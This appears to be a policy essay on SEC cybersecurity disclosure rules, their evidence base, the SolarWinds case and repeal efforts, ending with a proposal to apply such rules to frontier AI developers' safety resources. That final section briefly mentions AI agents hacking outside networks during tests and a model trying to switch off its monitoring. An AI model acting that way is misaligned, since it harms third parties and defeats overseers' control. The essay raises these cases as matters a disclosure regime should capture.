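The share of companies naming their security chief rose by 12 percentage points from 2020 to 2022 and by 42 points from 2022 to 2024. The rule probably caused much of the second increase, since Item 106 requires companies to identify the managers responsible and say whether they report to the board. But disclosure of a specific reporting schedule rose faster before the rule (26 points from 2020 to 2022) than after it (13 points). The SEC had dropped its proposed requirement to say how often the board hears about cybersecurity, so companies did not have to disclose a schedule.

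EY found that 81% of Fortune 100 companies assigned cybersecurity oversight to the audit committee, up from 61% in 2018.

Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Survey of Form 10-K Cybersecurity Disclosures by S&P 100 Cos* (2024) found that nearly all of the companies discussed hiring assessors, consultants, auditors or other third parties. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Form 10-K Cyber Disclosure Benchmarking* (2024), which also covered very large companies, found that all but one did.

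Item 106 doesn't require companies to name a security framework, but many do. In 2024, 47% of the Fortune 100 cited the NIST framework. Of the 27 companies in the Society for Corporate Governance's survey that cited any framework, 21 mentioned NIST. Clifford Chance's *Survey of Cybersecurity Disclosures in Annual Reports on Form 10-K* (2024), which covered a selection of large, established companies, found that NIST was cited less often. More than half of those companies cited a framework, but only about half of that group named NIST. Citing a framework shows little about how well a company follows it. NIST's framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so a company that has just begun using it and one that has used it for ten years can both cite it.

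Smaller companies disclose some topics almost as often as large ones. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Benchmarking* (2025), using data from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, found that 81% of S&P 500 companies and 76% of Russell 3000 companies disclosed a formal programme for managing cybersecurity risk from suppliers.

The gap was much wider for directors' expertise, the subject of the abandoned Item 407(j). Of S&P 500 companies, 10% disclosed no director with cybersecurity experience or expertise, compared with 41% of the Russell 3000. These figures imply far more expertise than Lowry and colleagues found, probably mostly because the definitions differ. ISS counts anyone who has ever worked for a company in information security or a relevant industry, so a software company's former head of sales could count.

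### Specific and generic descriptions

The parcel company from the earlier examples could cover much of Item 106 by writing that its security leadership regularly assesses threats, follows recognised standards and periodically updates the board, but any of its rivals could write the same. It could instead write that its security chief spent nine years defending a bank's network and briefs the audit committee every quarter, and that an outside firm tries to break into its depot systems once a year. An investor could then ask why if the next report left out the yearly tests.

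Many companies have been vague on at least some topics. In EY's 2024 figures, 38% of the Fortune 100 mentioned reports to the board but described their timing only in words like "regularly" or "periodically". PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures* found that 33% of filers gave a specific schedule and only 8% said directors had received cybersecurity training.

In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (April 2026), five banking and securities associations told the SEC that companies' Item 106 disclosures had converged on similar descriptions of risk frameworks, reporting lines, incident response and governance. They suggested that companies were partly copying their peers and partly adopting processes to suit the rule, as some commenters had predicted in 2022.

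The associations want the SEC to repeal Item 106, and they gave no measure of how similar the filings are. Some similarity is accurate reporting. If four-fifths of the largest companies assign cybersecurity to the audit committee, four-fifths should report that in their annual filings. To distinguish copied language from real similarity between companies, researchers would have to compare the filings with outside evidence, such as security scans or staff interviews.

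Still, SEC Chair Atkins thinks copying is a problem across annual reports. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), he said he sometimes hears that companies include a disclosure just because a peer has it, without considering whether it is material. He warned of a "disclosure death spiral" and told the corporate secretaries and lawyers in his audience that they were responsible for avoiding it.

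The associations also complained that Item 106 reveals too much, arguing that disclosing which officers run particular security processes gives criminals a searchable list of people to impersonate or trick. This worry is more concrete than most of those raised in 2022, although attackers can often find the same names on professional networking sites. The associations did not report any attack that started with an Item 106 disclosure.

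### Spending and staff

Companies are free to publish their security budgets in Item 1C. Many already mention the NIST framework there, which shows that companies will go beyond the required topics when it suits them.

Disclosing a budget is less attractive than citing a framework. If the parcel company published a budget of $50 million, it would have to publish next year's figure too or explain why it had stopped. It can cite a framework every year without inviting readers to compare its spending from one year to the next.

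Companies seem reluctant to disclose even numbers much smaller than a security budget. Clifford Chance found 15 companies with a management committee devoted to cybersecurity, and almost none of them gave the number of members, the simplest available fact about resources. Most disclosed process instead, describing the committee as a group of senior leaders from different departments.

### Whether filings predict breaches or move prices

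Most research on cybersecurity disclosure and share prices uses filings from before the rule. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca, Michaely and colleagues, 2022) scored US-listed companies by how closely their cybersecurity risk disclosures resembled those of companies that were later hacked. High scores predicted future attacks. Portfolios of high-scoring companies also outperformed other companies by up to 8.3% a year, though they did badly when concern about cyberattacks was high.

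*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) takes these results as evidence that investors demand a higher return for bearing cyber risk. If so, the SEC may have been too quick in 2023 to withdraw its suggestion that weak security raises a company's cost of capital. But the score measures exposure to attack, which depends on a company's business as well as its defences, so a well-protected payments company could score higher than a badly protected quarry.

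By contrast, an earlier study by Gordon and colleagues (2010) found that voluntary disclosures about information security were associated with higher market value in a panel of 1,641 firms. Companies with good security had more reason to volunteer the information, so investors may have been rewarding the security itself. Item 106 weakens this signal because companies with poor security must now write about it too.

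These findings may not apply to Item 106, which is mostly about how a company manages its risks. Researchers also have much less data on Item 106. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) built its risk score from 60,470 annual reports, an average of 8.6 per company. By December 2026, a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year had filed only three reports with an Item 106 disclosure.

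The rule's effect on security investment is even harder to measure. Nearly every registrant became subject to Item 106 at about the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group, and the filings rarely include security spending. Researchers could use surveys of security chiefs or data from insurers instead, but they would still have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of ransomware, higher insurance premiums and rising salaries, which could raise spending on their own.

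### What companies have reported about incidents

Many of the first companies to use Item 1.05 reported incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024, Microsoft used it to report that hackers linked to the Russian state had read the emails of some employees, including senior executives. Microsoft said the intrusion had not had a material impact on its operations.

These filings were a problem because an Item 1.05 report was supposed to serve as a warning to investors. In May 2024, Erik Gerding of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had decided were material. He suggested reporting other incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01, which covers voluntary disclosures. If a company later decided that such an incident was material, it would have four business days to file a new report under Item 1.05.

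Companies appear to have followed this advice. According to SIFMA, they made about 50 cybersecurity filings under Item 8.01 after Gerding's statement, and the number under Item 1.05 fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025.

*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) describes a system that sorts Form 8-K filings by their content rather than their item number. The system identified 309 filings about cybersecurity incidents, some from before the rule, and 48 of them used Item 1.05. Since the rule took effect, about two-thirds of such filings have used other items, mostly Item 8.01. The 48 Item 1.05 filings would be the remaining third, which implies roughly 144 filings since December 2023, although one incident can produce several.

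An investor who searched only for Item 1.05 would therefore miss most of the incidents that companies disclose. That is partly by design, since Item 1.05 is meant for material incidents. More worryingly, companies may use Item 8.01 to avoid calling an incident material, because that item has no deadline and no required contents. The filing counts can't show how often this happens.

The banking associations drew a different conclusion from the same trend, arguing that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because Item 8.01 and the other existing rules are enough. But companies made the shift after SEC staff asked them to move immaterial incidents out of Item 1.05, and it provides little evidence of whether they would report material incidents promptly without a deadline.

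Even a serious incident can look minor in its first report. In February 2024, UnitedHealth reported an attack on Change Healthcare, its subsidiary that processes insurance claims and payments for much of the US health system. UnitedHealth wrote that it had not determined that the attack was reasonably likely to have a material impact on its finances. The attack cost the company about $3 billion in 2024, a figure investors learned from its financial results over the following year.

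### Ransom threats and delayed reports

Criminals exploited the deadline at least once before it applied, as some commenters had feared. In November 2023, a ransomware group announced that it had complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the lending software company MeridianLink, had failed to file an incident report. The banking associations wrote in 2026 that attackers had used the rule to extort victims by threatening to report those who did not pay.

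A company that has met its obligations has little to fear from an attacker's complaint to the SEC, and criminals who hold stolen data can already threaten to publish it. The threat of a complaint puts more pressure on a company that is still deciding whether an incident is material and isn't sure the SEC would accept the time it has taken. It is unclear how often attackers make these threats or whether they lead victims to pay.

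The associations had other complaints about Item 1.05. They counted at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements that banks must already comply with, and argued that public reports alert attackers while agencies are still assessing the threat. They also warned that insurers might use an early filing to deny a claim, and that shareholders might sue over statements that turned out to be wrong.

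They called the delay for national security or public safety too narrow and complex, because a company must approach the government with detailed information while it is still responding to the attack. At least one company has obtained a delay, though. AT&T reported in July 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers, after the Justice Department had approved delays in May and June. AT&T filed under Item 1.05 but said it did not expect a material effect on its finances. Two months earlier, Gerding had tried to clarify when companies should use that item.

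### The SolarWinds case

The SEC's best-known attempt to punish a company for misdescribing its security was its lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. The statements at issue predated Item 106, but several resembled what companies now write under it.

In 2020, SolarWinds discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its network management software. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates, which the hackers used to break into federal agencies and companies. The US government linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. By the end of the month in which SolarWinds disclosed the attack, its share price had fallen about 35%.

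The SEC sued SolarWinds in October 2023, alleging that the company had misled investors for years, mainly through a security statement on its website. In that statement, SolarWinds wrote that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems, while its staff were documenting serious failures in both areas.

The SEC alleged that Brown and others received an internal SolarWinds document in September 2020 warning that security problems were arriving faster than engineers could fix them. An investor would have learned more from that warning than from most descriptions of processes. The SEC used the document as evidence that the company's public statements were misleading. It did not claim that SolarWinds had a separate duty to publish how many engineers it had.

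Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024:

| What the SEC challenged | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The website's security statement | Fraud claims could continue, because the SEC had plausibly alleged that the descriptions of passwords and access controls were false |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed, because the claims were too general for investors to rely on |
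| Risk factors in SEC filings | Dismissed, because the company had warned investors adequately |
| The first Form 8-K reports on the attack | Dismissed, because they were not misleading given what the company knew |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed, because the law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity in general |

The ruling allowed the SEC to try to prove that the security statement was false, but did not decide whether it was. On 20 November 2025, without having proved it, the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims against SolarWinds and Brown. It said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

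The ruling gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. SolarWinds escaped liability for general claims about its commitment to security but had to keep defending specific ones about passwords. An investigator can check the parcel company's claim that only staff who need customer records can open them, but not a claim that it takes data protection seriously. This may be one reason so many companies say only that they brief their boards "periodically".

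The SEC had more success with settlements. In October 2024, four technology companies breached by the same hackers agreed to pay about $7 million in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Unisys, which paid $4 million of the total, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew that hackers had already taken gigabytes of its data. Peirce and Uyeda objected. SIFMA quotes their statement that the SEC should treat companies hit by cyberattacks as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one".

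Both were in the minority then, but the SEC's leadership has since changed. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) describes a shift in the agency's enforcement priorities as well as its rulemaking. Companies that misdescribe their security can still face private lawsuits, and SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay its shareholders $26 million to settle one. Those suits usually follow a breach and a fall in the share price, so a company that misdescribes its security may never face one if it isn't breached.

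### The campaign to repeal the rule

The five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC on 22 May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. In their letter of 10 April 2026, they asked it to rescind Item 106 too. Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, reported that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information. Their requests to the SEC and Congress are consistent, because the associations want companies to tell the government about attacks privately before telling the public.

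Their main argument against Item 106, which Uyeda had also made in 2023, was that cybersecurity should not have disclosure requirements that other risks lack. They pointed out that Atkins had declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about artificial intelligence, on the grounds that existing rules already covered material information. They also complained that Item 106 takes time and attention away from security work.

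If the SEC won't repeal Item 106, the associations want it narrowed. Companies would describe how they fit cybersecurity into their wider risk management and strategy, and how the board oversees it, but only to the extent material. They would no longer have to disclose under Item 106 whether threats had affected the business, which would leave mostly a description of governance.

If the rule were fully repealed, companies could stop describing their committees and assessors, but they would still have to discuss material security costs in MD&A because Item 303 requires it. A company that spent $150 million rebuilding its systems after a breach might have to explain the cost without having to describe who was in charge of the work. The associations cited Item 303 as one of the rules that would continue to protect investors.

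### The SEC's review of its disclosure rules

Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026. According to Jones Day, he and the director of the Division of Corporation Finance argued in February for the "minimum effective dose of regulation" and criticised disclosure mandates that push companies to adopt particular governance practices. Peirce had made the same criticism of the cybersecurity rule.

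By July, the SEC had received more than 100 comment letters on the review. Atkins spoke favourably of a "materiality overlay", an idea in a few of them that would let a company leave out immaterial information even where Regulation S-K requires it. In his view, materiality always depends on an investor's financial returns.

A materiality overlay could change what Item 106 requires without changing its text. Every registrant must now describe how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, because that requirement has no materiality limit. With an overlay, a gravel company with few computers and no customer data might decide that the description wouldn't matter to its investors and leave it out.

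Atkins expects market forces to lead companies to disclose other information that investors want, just as companies already publish performance measures of their own choosing. Security budgets are a difficult case because, although investors could ask for them now, each company has reason to wait until its competitors publish first.

Other SEC proposals in 2026 also point towards less disclosure. 3BL Media's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules* reported in June on a plan to withdraw climate rules that had never taken effect. SEC (2026) announced a proposal to rescind the rule that lets shareholders put proposals to a vote at annual meetings. The November proposal on executive pay would require most companies to report the pay of two executives instead of five, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*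 (2026). It would also raise the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000.

None of these would change the cybersecurity rule. Item 106 is not on the SEC's list of Regulation S-K items that the executive pay proposal would amend. It is also not among the exemptions for smaller companies in Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* (2026), which summarizes a May proposal to reduce requirements for about 81% of public companies.

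However, that proposal would let all of those companies omit market risk disclosures, which only smaller companies can do now. Those disclosures were the best precedent for making companies put numbers on a risk. If the SEC adopts the proposal as written, a mid-sized company could stop reporting how a rise in fuel prices would affect it but would still have to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity.

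Any change to Item 106 would most likely come through a broader proposal called "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices". Cleary Gottlieb (2026) reported that the SEC's agenda listed it for October 2026, but warned that the agency can delay or drop agenda items. As of early December 2026, the SEC had not published the proposal or proposed any change to Item 106 or Item 1.05. Both items remain in force, so companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year are due to make their fourth Item 106 disclosures in early 2027.

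## Whether a security budget would tell investors or attackers anything

The SEC is now more likely to shrink Item 106 than to add a spending figure to it. The figure's value to investors would depend on what companies counted as security spending and how closely that spending is related to breaches. It could harm companies if attackers learned something from it that they couldn't already find out more easily.

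### What the figure would measure

Two hypothetical clothing retailers, Alder and Birch, each spend $200 million a year on IT. They have identical defences, which cost each company $18 million a year, including insurance. Alder reports only the spending its security chief controls, while Birch reports the total of security costs from across the company.

| Cost | Counted by Alder | Counted by Birch |
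| --- | --- | --- |
| Central security team and its tools | $8 million | $8 million |
| Security engineers in product teams | Nothing | $5 million |
| Security services from the cloud provider | Nothing | $3 million |
| Cyber insurance | Nothing | $2 million |
| Reported total | $8 million | $18 million |
| Share of IT spending | 4% | 9% |

An investor who saw only the percentages might conclude that Birch takes security more than twice as seriously as Alder, but neither company has lied. Alder counts its product engineers as a product development cost, which is reasonable because they may spend half the week on other work. Cloud providers often include security in the price of hosting, so Birch had to estimate the security portion. Whether to count insurance is also debatable, because it pays for losses without directly preventing them.

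The percentage also depends on the rest of the IT budget. If Birch spends another $40 million on AI software, its security share falls from 9% to 7.5%, even though it has cut nothing. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a survey of 587 security chiefs, found that their budgets grew by an average of 4% in 2025 but fell from 11.9% of IT spending to 10.9% because IT spending grew faster.

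Other surveys give much lower shares. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget With No End* (2025) puts security at around 7% of the IT budget, up from about 2% a decade earlier. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports 5.8%, from a 2026 benchmark by RH-ISAC, a group of retailers and hospitality companies that share information about threats.

Part of the gap is probably real, since about two-fifths of the security chiefs in the IANS survey work in finance or technology. But differences in definitions probably contribute too. IANS divides budgets into eight categories, such as staff, software and outsourcing, and none of them is insurance. A company that counts insurance as security spending would have to leave it out or put it in the wrong category.

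The RH-ISAC averages are also hard to reconcile with one another. Security averages 0.75% of revenue and IT averages 3.9%, which would make security about 19% of IT spending, but the reported average is 5.8%. Averages of ratios needn't match exactly, and some companies may have skipped some questions, but the gap is large. An investor should be wary of using such a benchmark to judge whether a company spends too little.

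The parcel company's $50 million security budget is 0.63% of its revenue, slightly below the IANS average of 0.69%. Counting its $12 million network upgrade as security spending would raise that share above the average.

A common definition would help, and the US government already has one for its own agencies. USDA, the Department of Agriculture, explains that a 2017 law requires agencies to report their cybersecurity spending to Congress using definitions from the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. But the results are still hard to compare. The Office of Management and Budget's *Information Technology and Cybersecurity Funding* (2024) contains both IT and cybersecurity estimates for 2025, from which the last column below follows:

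| Agency | IT spending | Cybersecurity spending | Cybersecurity as a share of IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of Labor | $953 million | $79 million | 8% |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | $8,833 million | $952 million | 11% |
| Department of Homeland Security | $11,116 million | $3,152 million | 28% |
| National Science Foundation | $201 million | $294 million | 146% |

The National Science Foundation's cybersecurity figure probably includes grants for university research on the subject. The foundation does not spend more on protecting its computers than on the computers themselves. The Department of Homeland Security's figure is high partly because the department provides security tools to other agencies, as MeriTalk's *Federal Cyber Spend Up 5 Percent in White House FY2020 Budget* noted about an earlier budget.

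A budget is also only a plan, so investors would learn more from what a company had spent. GovWin's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) reports, for example, that the government requested $11.7 billion for civilian agencies' cybersecurity in fiscal 2026 and later estimated that the agencies would spend $12.5 billion.

Investors would probably learn most from changes in one company's budget over time. If Alder reported $8 million one year and $5 million the next under the same definition, investors could ask what it had stopped doing. The SEC could make such comparisons more reliable by requiring companies to list what they include and to restate earlier figures when the list changes. Even then, Alder could move six engineers from its central team into product teams and report a lower figure without weakening its defences.

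### The Gordon–Loeb model

Even if a security budget were measured perfectly, investors would still have to work out whether it was the right size. The best-known attempt to answer that question is Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*.

The model deals with one set of information, such as a customer database, and has three main quantities:

- *L* is the potential loss to the company from a breach, adjusted for the chance that anyone attacks at all.
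- *v* is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack still succeeds after the company invests an amount *z*.

Without further investment, the expected loss is *vL*. Investing *z* reduces it to *S(z, v)L*, so the net benefit is (*v* − *S(z, v)*)*L* − *z*. In the model, each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by one dollar.

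Gordon and Loeb worked out the best investment for two classes of breach function, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where the constants α and β represent how well security spending works. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper by Gordon, Loeb and a co-author, restates their result that the best investment in either class never exceeds *vL*/*e*, or roughly 37% of the expected loss.

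If a breach would cost $200 million and the vulnerability is 20%, the expected loss is $40 million and the ceiling is $14.7 million. The best investment may be well below the ceiling. With the first function and β = 1, it equals (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α. The table below applies this formula to three companies that differ only in how much protection they get for their money, with α measured per $1 million.

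| α | Best investment | Remaining chance that an attack succeeds | Remaining expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 10% | $20 million |
| 0.4 | $7.5 million | 5% | $10 million |
| 1.6 | $4.4 million | 2.5% | $5 million |

All three companies are spending the right amount, but the one that spends the most is four times as likely to lose its data in an attack as the one that spends the least. An investor who ranked them by budget would put them in reverse order of security. The pattern doesn't hold if spending works badly enough (α of 0.025 or less in this example), because the best investment is then zero.

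Gordon and Loeb also found that a company should not necessarily concentrate its spending on its most vulnerable information. With the second function, if almost any attack would succeed, extra spending reduces the danger too slowly to be worth the money. A low budget can therefore be a sensible response to high vulnerability, though investors might still want to know about it.

An investor could try to use the ceiling to work backward from a budget to expected losses. If the parcel company's managers followed the model, their $50 million budget would imply that they expected to lose at least $136 million a year without it. But probably few managers set budgets this way. IANS advises security chiefs to research what their peers spend before asking for more money, and a budget copied from peers contains little information about the company's own risk.

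The 37% limit holds only for breach functions of certain shapes. If a $30 million system would remove a company's whole $40 million expected loss and nothing cheaper would help, the company should buy it, even though it costs 75% of that loss. Companies also have to guess at *L*, *v* and the effect of spending, and attackers keep changing all three.

*Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow 2016) explains another limit, which is that *L* includes only the company's own losses. If thieves use stolen records to empty customers' bank accounts, the model ignores those losses unless the company has to pay for them or loses business. This suits shareholders, who mostly care about the company's losses, but the best budget for them may be too small for customers.

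### Whether higher spending prevents breaches

In April 2014, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that by the end of the year the bank would be spending more than $250 million annually on cybersecurity, with about 1,000 people working on it. That summer, hackers stole contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses. According to press reports, they got in through a server where the bank had not turned on two-factor login, a cheap and common precaution. By 2019, the bank was spending nearly $600 million a year.

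One breach doesn't show that the $250 million was wasted, since the bank may have stopped hundreds of other attacks. But the case illustrates two problems with comparing budgets and breaches. Companies with more to protect spend more on security, and attackers may also try harder to break into them. Breaches can also lead to higher spending. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) examines how companies hire security staff after a breach and whether the hiring is substantive or merely symbolic.

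*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) centers on the same distinction. The study followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 breaches. It measured investment by counting the types of security system each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. The median hospital used one type in 2005 and four in 2010.

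The researchers expected hospitals with more security systems to have fewer breaches, but they found no such direct effect. They then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In the group they called substantive adopters, security systems reduced breaches, though the benefit took time to appear. Among the others, called symbolic adopters, which tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, the systems were less effective and breaches became more likely.

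In the IANS report, a recruiter who works with security chiefs says they often get money for tools but not for staff, so their teams can't use everything the tools can do. For example, a hospital might buy an intrusion detection system but have nobody to read its alerts at night. The purchase would increase its security budget and add to its list of systems, but an attacker who broke in at 2 a.m. might go unnoticed until morning.

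But the hospital study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Angst and colleagues could not observe whether a hospital really used its systems. They inferred this partly from its pattern of breaches, so it is not surprising that the "symbolic" group did worse. They had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but the model put most of them in the other group. The label may therefore reflect something else, such as a shortage of money or skilled staff.

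Angst and colleagues also counted a breach anywhere in a hospital chain against every hospital in the chain. This gave them 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals with more security resources had fewer incidents, and Angst and colleagues cite a 1990 study with a similar result outside healthcare.

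None of this is direct evidence about dollar budgets, because the hospital researchers counted systems rather than money. A $5,000 firewall and a $2 million identity management system would each have counted as one system. The most reasonable reading is that security spending can reduce breaches, but that the effect depends heavily on how an organisation uses what it buys. If so, a process disclosure and a budget would be more useful together than either alone. For example, an investor who knew that a company had doubled its spending on monitoring would also want to know whether anyone was reviewing the output.

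### Whether a total would help attackers

The security objection to publishing budgets is that a low figure would mark a company as an easy target. A ransomware group could rank every listed company by security spending as a share of revenue and start at the bottom. Even with inaccurate figures, the list could save the group some time if the bottom fifth of companies were slightly easier to break into on average, since a wrong guess would waste little effort.

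An internet scan shows attackers which servers are unpatched today, whereas a security budget in an annual report would show only what a company spent on security last year. A ransomware group would also want to know whether a victim could afford a large ransom, but listed companies already publish their revenue and cash. The studies the SEC cited found little sign that even detailed risk factor disclosures attract attacks.

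Some large companies evidently don't think their total security spending needs to be secret. JPMorgan Chase has voluntarily disclosed its figure several times, and Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that the bank spent more than $1 billion a year. In the same year, Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years and Microsoft promised $20 billion. Both figures covered more than the companies' own defences. Google's, for example, included work on the security of open-source software.

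These announcements are poor evidence on soft targets, because companies that spend a lot on security have good reason to advertise it, and companies with tiny budgets have probably never announced them.

The federal government's figures are a better test because they include agencies with very small budgets. For 2025, the Office of Management and Budget listed $0.2 million for the Federal Maritime Commission, $0.5 million for the Selective Service System, which registers people for a possible military draft, and $70 million for the SEC. The government also publishes planned cuts. In April 2026, GovWin reported that the Treasury's cybersecurity budget was due to fall by 10% to $734 million in fiscal 2027.

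USDA goes further and divides its spending by bureau and type of work. Anyone can see that the Forest Service expected to cut security spending by a third, from $19.5 million in 2025 to $12.8 million in 2026. The Foreign Agricultural Service lists nothing for detecting attacks, responding to them or recovering from them. Its network is probably still monitored, because the department's central IT office planned to spend about $70 million on detection, but an attacker might conclude from the bureau's figures that it isn't.

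The government does withhold some figures. In 2019, it published a cybersecurity budget total of $17.4 billion for the following fiscal year, and the Office of Management and Budget warned that the total left out some sensitive activities, according to MeriTalk. Bloomberg Government's *FY 2020 Cyber Budget Request Grows* reported that the same budget was less detailed than the previous one and that the Pentagon had withheld some figures for its bureaus because they were sensitive. The government still published a total of $9.6 billion for the Pentagon, but its 2024 tables left the Pentagon out.

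In 2019, at least, officials seem to have worried more about detail than totals. They have continued to publish figures for civilian agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) lists tables of cybersecurity spending by agency and type of work among the 2027 budget documents.

This is only modest evidence that publishing security budgets is safe for companies. Foreign spies choose government agencies for their secrets and would attack the Treasury whatever it spent on security. Criminals looking for a ransom have thousands of companies to choose from and may care more about which is easiest to break into. Federal agencies are also attacked so often that researchers would struggle to detect any extra attacks caused by publishing the tables.

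A single annual total would probably not help attackers much. The risk would be greatest, and investors would learn the most, when a company reported a sudden deep cut or an obviously inadequate amount, such as $40,000 for a hospital chain. The SEC could reduce the risk by letting companies report a range, such as $25 million to $50 million, but a range that wide could hide a cut of almost half.

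### Requiring adequate resources without publishing the amount

Financial regulators in New York and the European Union require companies to give cybersecurity enough resources, but do not require them to publish how much they spend.

In New York, the boards of state-licensed banks, insurers and other financial companies must confirm that management "has allocated sufficient resources to implement and maintain an effective cybersecurity program" (*N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*). The New York State Department of Financial Services added this duty in its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Finalizes Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation*, the security chief and the highest-ranking executive must both certify each year that the company complies with the regulation.

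The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. Article 5 requires a company's management body to allocate an appropriate budget for digital resilience, including staff training, and to review it periodically. Some smaller firms follow simpler rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 28 Governance and organisation*, which require them to review the budget at least once a year.

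Neither law defines how much is enough. This avoids the problem of Alder and Birch, because a regulator can look at what a company has instead of comparing percentages. It also gives attackers no figures for ranking companies. But it leaves the first judgement to the people who set the budget, who have a reason to call it sufficient. In the IANS survey, only 11% of security chiefs said they had enough staff. Security chiefs have a reason to ask for more, but very likely more than 11% of New York's boards confirmed that their companies had sufficient resources.

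The New York duty resembles the assurance of adequate investment that the NACD suggested to the SEC. Shareholders could not easily have checked that assurance, but a financial regulator can ask for the budget, interview the security chief and penalise a company whose board confirmed something untrue. A company supervised this way has some reason to record what its security chief asked for and why it refused any of those requests.

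Investors benefit only indirectly from this approach. They can assume that someone with access to the figures may be checking them, but they can't compare companies' budgets or see when a budget falls.

The SEC could not easily copy it, because the agency doesn't inspect the security of ordinary public companies as financial regulators inspect banks. A duty to provide adequate resources would also regulate how companies manage cybersecurity, which the SEC said in 2023 it was not trying to do. The SEC could instead require companies to disclose whether the board had reviewed the security budget and whether management had turned down any major request from the security chief. The first disclosure would be close to the dropped element on financial oversight, and most companies could repeat the same sentence every year. The second would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate, but companies might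 respond by discouraging security chiefs from making requests that management expected to refuse.

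## The rule as a model for reporting AI safety resources

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already publish a good deal about how they manage those models' risks. Laws in California and New York and a European code rely mainly on such descriptions, as Item 106 does. Someone who wants to know how many people a developer employs on safety, or how much of its computing power they get, has much the same problem as an investor looking for the parcel company's security budget.

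### Adapting the three parts

Item 106's process requirement is the easiest to adapt. A developer could describe how it tests a model for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), whether outsiders take part in the tests, and how the results affect the decision to release the model. The description would also have to cover internal use, because developers use new models inside the company before releasing them. The governance requirement needs one addition, whether the executive in charge of safety can stop a release, because the existing rule concerns security chiefs, who rarely have to veto the company's main product.

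The incident requirement would need the most change to work for AI safety. Item 1.05 covers unauthorised events that endanger the registrant's own systems or information. If someone stole a developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer would probably have to report it. But if one of its AI agents broke into someone else's network during a test, the developer's own systems might be unharmed and Item 1.05 might not apply.

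*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of the developer Anthropic. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where its model Claude hacked outsiders. The company later walked the letter back.

An AI incident rule would also have to cover failed attempts, such as a model trying and failing to switch off its monitoring. Such an attempt costs the developer almost nothing, so it may not be material to investors, even though it could be the most important event at the company that year.

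### Three versions of one disclosure

Suppose an invented developer called Marram employs 3,500 people. Its first attempt at a disclosure follows Item 106 and describes only processes:

> We test every new model for dangerous abilities before we release it or use it widely inside the company. Outside evaluators take part in the tests. Our head of safety can delay a release and reports every quarter to the board's safety committee, whose chair spent eleven years regulating nuclear power stations. Staff must report serious incidents to the committee within two days.

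A reader of Marram's statement learns who is in charge of safety and what they are supposed to do. Some of this is specific enough to check, since the statement is false if Marram releases a model without testing it. But the reader can't tell whether the head of safety has a staff of 14 or 140, or whether the tests take two days or two months.

Marram then adds a sentence like the assurance that the NACD suggested to the SEC:

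> The board has reviewed the staff and computing power available for this work and considers them adequate for the risks.

The reader knows that the directors looked at the resources and were willing to defend them. But any developer could write the same sentence, and Marram could repeat it every year while safety shrank as a share of the company. An outsider would struggle to prove it false because there is no agreed standard for how much is adequate.

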